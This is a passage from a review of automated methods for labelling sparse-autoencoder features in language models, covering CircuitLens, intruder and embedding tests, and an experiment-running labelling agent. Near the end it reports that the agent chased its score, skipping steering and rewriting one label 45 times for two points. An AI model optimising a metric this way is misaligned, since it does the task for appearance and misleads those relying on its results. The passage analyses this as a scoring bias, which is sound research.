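WeightLens can give a surface label to a feature that also depends on context. One Gemma feature fires on "receptor" by itself, but also on Python code that draws plots. WeightLens found only "receptor", because plotting words such as "plotted" didn't activate the feature on their own.

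Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a language model to measure two qualities that help explain this. *Clarity* is high if text written from the label activates the feature. *Purity* is high if the feature activates mainly on text that fits the label. In layer 12 of Gemma, WeightLens labels scored higher than Neuronpedia's on clarity (0.47 against 0.28) but lower on purity (0.55 against 0.67). Text written from a WeightLens label activates the feature more reliably, but the label leaves out more of what activates it.

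They also found that Neuronpedia's labels were worse for features without a confirmed token. This comparison is close to the one EleutherAI's check would allow between context-independent and context-dependent features. It doesn't identify the cause of the difference, because context-dependent features are both harder to explain and harder to activate with newly written text.

For features that need context, CircuitLens traces which earlier tokens helped to activate them. The contribution of an earlier token s to a feature at token t, through one attention head, is

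contribution = A(t, s) × (e · W r_s)

where A(t, s) is how much token t attends to token s, r_s is the activation vector at s before that layer, W is what the head does to the information it moves, and e is the feature's encoder direction. CircuitLens keeps the strongest contributors, hides most of the other text and shows the explainer what is left.

For the "stop" feature, the method of Golimblevskaia and colleagues should show the explainer both "don't" and "stop", whereas the standard prompt marks only "stop". For one real feature, the remaining text included "targets [...] were identified [...] from". This feature fires on words such as "on" and on some verbs, but it mainly helps the model produce phrases such as "based on". The researchers therefore also show the explainer the output tokens that the feature influenced.

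One method groups the passages that activate a feature by which earlier features and attention heads contributed to the activation. The explainer labels each group separately, and a later step combines the labels. The combined label is then less likely to omit a rare use of the feature in favor of a common one.

The instructions push the explainer towards surface patterns. They begin "Do NOT start by interpreting semantics" and require it to treat the passages as raw strings. The explainer has to count repeated words, punctuation and parts of words before it looks for a broader concept, and if one literal pattern dominates, the label must be that pattern. This is a sensible correction for labels like "lasting, enduring, eternal states" on a feature that fires on "forever". But if a feature fires on changes of plan that are worded in many different ways, the explainer might find no repeated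 string and return "No concept found", or base its label on a comma that several passages happen to share.

With the same large collection of text, the full method scored as follows against labels written from the strongest activations:

| Gemma layer | Clarity, standard | Clarity, CircuitLens | Purity, standard | Purity, CircuitLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
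| 25 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The largest gain is in the first layer, where many features respond to particular tokens and literal labels work well. In layer 12, where most features depend heavily on context, clarity remained low even with CircuitLens. The comparison changes the hidden text, the grouping and the instructions at once, so the gains could come from any of them. Testing the literal instructions with ordinary passages would show whether the instructions help on their own, and for which kinds of feature.

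### Testing features without labels

A feature may score low because its explanation is poor or because nobody could explain the feature. Paulo and Belrose try to separate these possibilities by testing the feature without an explanation, so the score doesn't depend on the explainer, though it still depends on the scorer.

In the main test, *intruder detection*, a person or language model reads five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature about equally strongly, and the fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate it. Marks show the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. The reader has to pick the intruder, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

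Paulo and Belrose took this test themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They picked the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time for passages with the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. This is close agreement, but Paulo and Belrose had designed the test, and they saw only about 10 to 20 questions per feature.

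The test probably favours features that respond to the same word every time. If four passages have a mark around "stop" and the fifth has one around "green", a reader can find the intruder by comparing the marked words. For a feature that responds to changes of plan, the marks might be around "instead", "actually" and "let's", and the reader would have to work out what those words have in common. The second feature could be just as coherent but get a lower score.

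Some of the published correlations are consistent with this:

| Compared with | Intruder test, people | Intruder test, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Intruder scores are closer to fuzzing scores, which depend on marked tokens, than to detection scores, which depend on whole passages. But 56 features are too few to support strong conclusions about these differences, and Paulo and Belrose don't compare lexical features with abstract ones.

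A better intruder would contain the same marked word in a context where the feature is inactive, such as "the bus stop". A reader could then pick it out only by noticing the context. If a feature fires on every "stop", no such intruder exists, so failing to find one would be good evidence that the feature is lexical.

*Example embedding*, their cheaper test, uses a small model to turn passages into vectors. It takes a new activating passage, q, and calculates

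Δ = (1/N) [ Σ cos(q, activating passage) − Σ cos(q, non-activating passage) ]

where cos is cosine similarity and each sum covers N passages. A positive value means that q is closer to the other activating passages. A matching calculation starts from a non-activating passage.

This test is likely to have the opposite bias. Paulo and Belrose say its main weakness is low sensitivity to the active token. A feature for medicine would score well because its passages share a topic, but a feature for "stop" might look incoherent because its passages could be about anything. Comparing the two tests might help sort features, although neither provides a label.

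Paulo and Belrose also used intruders that activate the feature, but more or less strongly than the other four passages. When Llama 3.1 70B was shown four of the most strongly activating passages and one weakly activating passage, it identified the weak one 51% of the time. If strong and weak activations had the same meaning, the rate would have been close to 20%. This supports showing explainers the whole range of activations, as with "buffer" and "Buffy", but it doesn't show which part of the range a label should emphasise.

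### Agents that run experiments

An agent can write test sentences, run them through the model and revise a label when a prediction fails. In a 2026 report on LessWrong, an online forum, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent that does this with Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared its labels with those from Delphi, the software released by Paulo and colleagues, and with labels written by interpretability researchers.

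They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A label had to cover most activations, be concise, survive tests with unusual cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on output. Nineteen labels failed:

| Problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
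| Unclear or too long | 3 |

The examples include both labels that wrongly name a surface pattern and labels that miss one. Delphi labeled a feature that responds to nouns about television as the preposition "on", and the agent corrected it. Delphi also labeled a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" as "short substrings", missing the simple spelling pattern.

The agent could read strong and weak activations, see which tokens a feature promotes, and steer the model. It could also write sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that shouldn't, and matched pairs that differ in one respect. For instance, it used sentences about music videos to show that one feature tracked recorded evidence rather than the word "video". These tools give the explainer more evidence, so it can discover that a label is too literal or too abstract before it answers.

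Parkhamchuk and Payne then scored labels from all three sources for 27 features. The experts could use Neuronpedia to test their own sentences and steer the model. Haiku wrote both sets of automated labels and did the scoring.

| Label from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
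| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |

The experts may have written worse labels, or the scores may underrate their labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne favour the second explanation, and one of their examples supports it strongly. Delphi labelled a feature "The phrase 'so far'", and this label scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the same feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and their label scored 59%.

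If half of the test passages activated the feature, Haiku must have accepted at least 95% of those when it used Delphi's label. The experts' label also covers "so far", so a scorer that applied it correctly should have accepted nearly all of them too. It would have made few extra mistakes on passages that didn't activate the feature, since "thus far" and "to date" are uncommon. The low score therefore seems to come from how Haiku applied the experts' label.

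The score seems to have penalised conditions, or perhaps an unfamiliar way of writing them. It wasn't penalising abstraction, because both labels in this example are surface labels. Either penalty matters for context-dependent features, because a label such as "'stop' after a negation" needs a condition to be accurate.

Another expert label described a feature's effect on output, as anticipating a word related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, which doesn't test effects on output, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

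A third case is less favourable to the experts. Their label about grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A label that was merely confusing should have scored near 50%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the label led Haiku to the wrong passages, either because Haiku misread it or because the label was wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate in manual tests, which would suggest that Haiku misread it.

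Paulo and colleagues' human labels for 100 features scored about as well as Llama's and Claude's on detection and fuzzing, so human labels don't always score badly. The instructions may explain the difference, since Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote labels to meet the five criteria, with exceptions and effects on output. The experts' labels also had nearly equal embedding scores, which suggests that most were about the right subject, although that test doesn't measure whether the conditions were correct.

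The evidence suggests that the scores undervalue detailed labels, but it doesn't establish that the experts' labels were better, because they were judged by the same criteria the experts had been trying to meet. A fairer comparison would use new sentences for which two labels give different predictions. Running sentences with "thus far" and "to date" through the model would show directly whether the longer label for the "so far" feature is more accurate. Rewriting the expert labels in Delphi's style, without changing their content, would show how much of the gap comes from wording.

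Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the features themselves limit how high any label can score. They grouped the 27 features by the share of activation that falls on the most common token:

| Share on one token | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 10–20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
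| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

Scores fall as activity spreads over more tokens, as they did in Heap and colleagues' random models. Again, the cause could be either the features or the tests. The groups are also very small. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi, so neither had achieved the best possible score.

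That script and the agent's behaviour show how a biased score can undo a correction. The agent rarely used steering, even for features that are mainly about output, because what it found that way didn't raise its scores. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests, then rewrote the label 45 times to try to gain two points, without investigating further. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's.

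The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so labelling this dictionary of about 16,000 features would cost roughly $6,000 to $28,000. The expense is easier to justify for the few dozen features that a safety team might monitor. The team could then read the agent's failed predictions and counterexamples, which are more useful than a detection score for deciding whether to trust a label.
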